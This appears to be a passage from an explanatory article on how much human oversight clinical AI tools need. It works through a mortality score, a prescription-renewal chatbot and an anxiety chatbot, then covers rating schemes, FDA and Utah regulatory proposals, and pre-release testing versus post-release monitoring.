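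This failure might never be noticed. If the patient dies, the score looks correct, so the doctor learns nothing from the mistake. The program may even look more accurate in an audit the more people misuse it. The treating doctor is best placed to catch the error, when deciding on treatment.

The doctor should therefore still make the decision, and the hospital should forbid using the score to limit treatment. The hospital should also audit how doctors use the score. It could compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be about equally ill. If those above it get less treatment on a ward, the hospital should stop showing the score there until it knows why.

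Doctors can do this without knowing how the algorithm works, but they need to know what the score means, for instance that 55 of the last 100 patients with that score were still alive after three months.

Some clinicians would keep the score off acute wards because misuse is so hard to see. Others would reply that doctors make rough guesses about who is dying anyway, and that without a prompt many patients never get the conversation. People could also disagree about telling patients. A general notice might be enough if doctors treat the score as one input among many, but if they tend to defer to it, asking for consent would seem more appropriate under Stein and colleagues' tiers.

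### A prescription-renewal chatbot

For a renewal program, the answers depend on the drug. An unnecessary renewal of vitamin E does little harm, so the program can release it. For apixaban, the worst credible failure is renewing it for someone who has started to bleed. The harm would probably show up within days, but it would show up at an emergency department, which may never tell the company.

The patient could catch this if they knew which symptoms mattered, and a pharmacist might notice a new drug that interacts with apixaban. A physician who reads only the patient's answers would add little. Applying the third step therefore means getting better information before adding another approval. The program could require a recent kidney test and confirmation of the renewal by a physician who can phone the patient, and it could escalate any report of bleeding.

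The patient should see a plain list of warning symptoms. They should also see the facts the program relied on, such as "no new medicines since March", so they can correct any errors. The physician should see what information is missing. If the laboratory connection fails, the program could drop to A2 for drugs that depend on test results and keep renewing vitamin E. A serious bleed after a renewal could pause autonomous renewals of that drug until someone outside the company has investigated, with physicians handling requests in the meantime.

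The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues, much as Utah's medical board did, that treating renewals as low-risk administration is unsafe. Someone who accepts this would have a physician confirm most renewals, while someone who thinks patients would get a rushed approval or run out of pills without the program would let more renewals through without that confirmation. They could follow the same six steps and agree about every danger, yet still disagree about what the program is replacing.

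### A mental health chatbot

Suppose an app offers exercises for mild anxiety to adults at home, with no therapist involved. The task has to be defined as the whole series of conversations, not single replies. The worst credible failure is that a user becomes manic or suicidal and the app encourages them for weeks, and the company might never find out.

The user may be the person least able to notice warning signs. A relative might notice them first, but can't see the conversations and may have nobody to tell. Oversight therefore has to come from software that looks for warning signs across conversations, and staff who can respond.

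"Confirm" rarely works here, because someone in distress can't wait until morning for a clinician to approve a reply. Most outputs therefore have to be either safe enough to release without approval or serious enough to escalate. Changes to the treatment plan are an exception. If a therapist worked alongside the app, they could approve a new exposure exercise before the next session.

Users need a plain statement of what the app can't handle and who to call. Staff would learn more from a timeline of night-time use and recurring beliefs than from the reasons behind each reply. A sudden shutdown could leave a frightened person alone, so the app could instead stop offering therapy, keep its replies short and help the user reach a person.

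The hardest disagreements are about privacy and access. Close monitoring protects people who become ill but lets strangers read conversations that users thought were private. Requiring a therapist would make the app safer but exclude people who can't get one. Stein and colleagues discuss a chatbot that clinicians have shown to improve therapy for depression. Refusing to use it could leave the patient worse off, so Stein and colleagues would require informed consent instead. But consent from someone who is well may not settle what they would want during a manic episode. Asking users at the start to name a person whom staff may contact would partly address this.

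### Raters who disagree and makers who prefer a low rating

The anxiety app is also hard to place on Liu and Liu's scale. One rater might put its replies at A0 because they only inform, and another at A3 because each message reaches the user without anyone approving it. Both ratings are defensible but would lead to very different oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) raised a similar concern about the FDA's two-axis grid.

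Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, scored the evidence for different uses of AI in running clinical trials from 0 to 8. The two highest-scoring uses kept their places when they changed how much each criterion counted. But one author assigned the scores and another checked them, so this doesn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed. A better test would give ten raters the same 40 tool descriptions and count how often they put a tool on the same side of the delegation boundary.

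These schemes have hardly been tested for their effects on patients. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether raters agree, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care. Pan and colleagues and Wójcik and colleagues both describe their own frameworks as unvalidated. Although patients are not known to do better under such schemes, there is a case for using them now because they make people write down who is supposed to catch which failure.

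Companies also have a stake in how their tools are rated. A low rating usually means they have less evidence to collect, and under Utah's draft an "assistive" tool wouldn't need a special agreement with the state. But payment could give companies a reason to want a higher rating. Nonalgorithmic reports that a draft bill from Senator Cassidy would set up a Medicare trial of payments for AI that carries out clinical tasks by itself. A company might then want to call the same tool assistive in Utah and autonomous when it bills Medicare. Using a single public rating for both purposes would make that harder.

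Outside raters would help too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* has the office consult external reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, including members of relevant boards, and try to make the product fail before signing an agreement. That is better than relying on the company's description. But the state's medical board learned of Doctronic's agreement only after launch, so either the process has changed since or it didn't include the board in that case.

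### Uses drift and models change

A correct rating can become wrong even if the software stays the same, for example when night staff start using a tool meant for specialists or a hospital extends it to sicker patients. Utah's draft would require hospitals to record each tool's version, class and patients, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review it, who is told about failures, and who is legally responsible. Every few months, a hospital could compare that record with the tool's logs to see where actual use differs from it.

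Hospitals may soon have less information for deciding how much oversight and explanation a tool needs. From 28 December, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic. Utah would have hospitals obtain the information themselves, which will be easier for a large health system than for a rural clinic.

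Arnold & Porter note that a device's software can change when its maker updates it or when another company updates the underlying model. The FDA is considering responses that range from internal documentation to approval before each change. One option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and then doesn't need a new application for each. Lenz points out that current quality rules call for new checks when a design changes, but performance can also drift without a distinct change to trigger those checks. Makers should therefore retest on a fixed schedule as well as after updates.

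### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples and watching for declining performance. At an earlier meeting, FDA advisers suggested reviewing chat transcripts periodically and creating a central database of errors, according to RAPS.

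There is a good argument for releasing a device before all its risks are known and monitoring it afterward. No maker can test every conversation in advance, and a serious error that happens once in 10,000 cases may not appear until thousands of people have used the device. Waiting for certainty also harms patients who would have benefited. Because models change after release, even a device with excellent evidence at the start needs monitoring.

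The argument against relying on monitoring is that it finds harm only after it has happened, and often slowly. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases a month, and an update raises its serious errors from 1 a month to 20. If clinicians review 5% of cases and recognise 70% of the serious errors they see, they have about a 50% chance of finding none in the first month. On average, they would take about six weeks to find one, by which time the tool would have made nearly 30.

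Testing the update before release would work much better in this example. If the maker ran it on 3,000 stored cases with known answers, it would expect to find about 6 serious errors instead of 0.3, without putting any patient at risk. But this works only if the stored cases include the kind of situation the update handles badly and the maker knows about the update in time.

It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA asked for views on monitoring AI devices in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new universal requirements. If the FDA relaxed its pre-release requirements while this disagreement continued,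 patients could lose protection from checks both before and after release.

The trade makes most sense for tools whose failures are noticed quickly by someone who will report them, before the damage is permanent. A program that adjusts blood pressure tablets for patients who measure their pressure every day might qualify. The mortality score wouldn't, because its worst failure looks like a success. Neither would a chatbot that could reinforce a user's delusion for weeks without anyone else knowing.

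The FDA could at first limit how many people use even a suitable tool. With 1,000 cases a month instead of 10,000, the faulty update in the example would cause about 2 serious errors a month instead of 20. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would take twice the work of reviewing the 5% sample, but would give clinicians about a 75% chance of finding an error in the first month.
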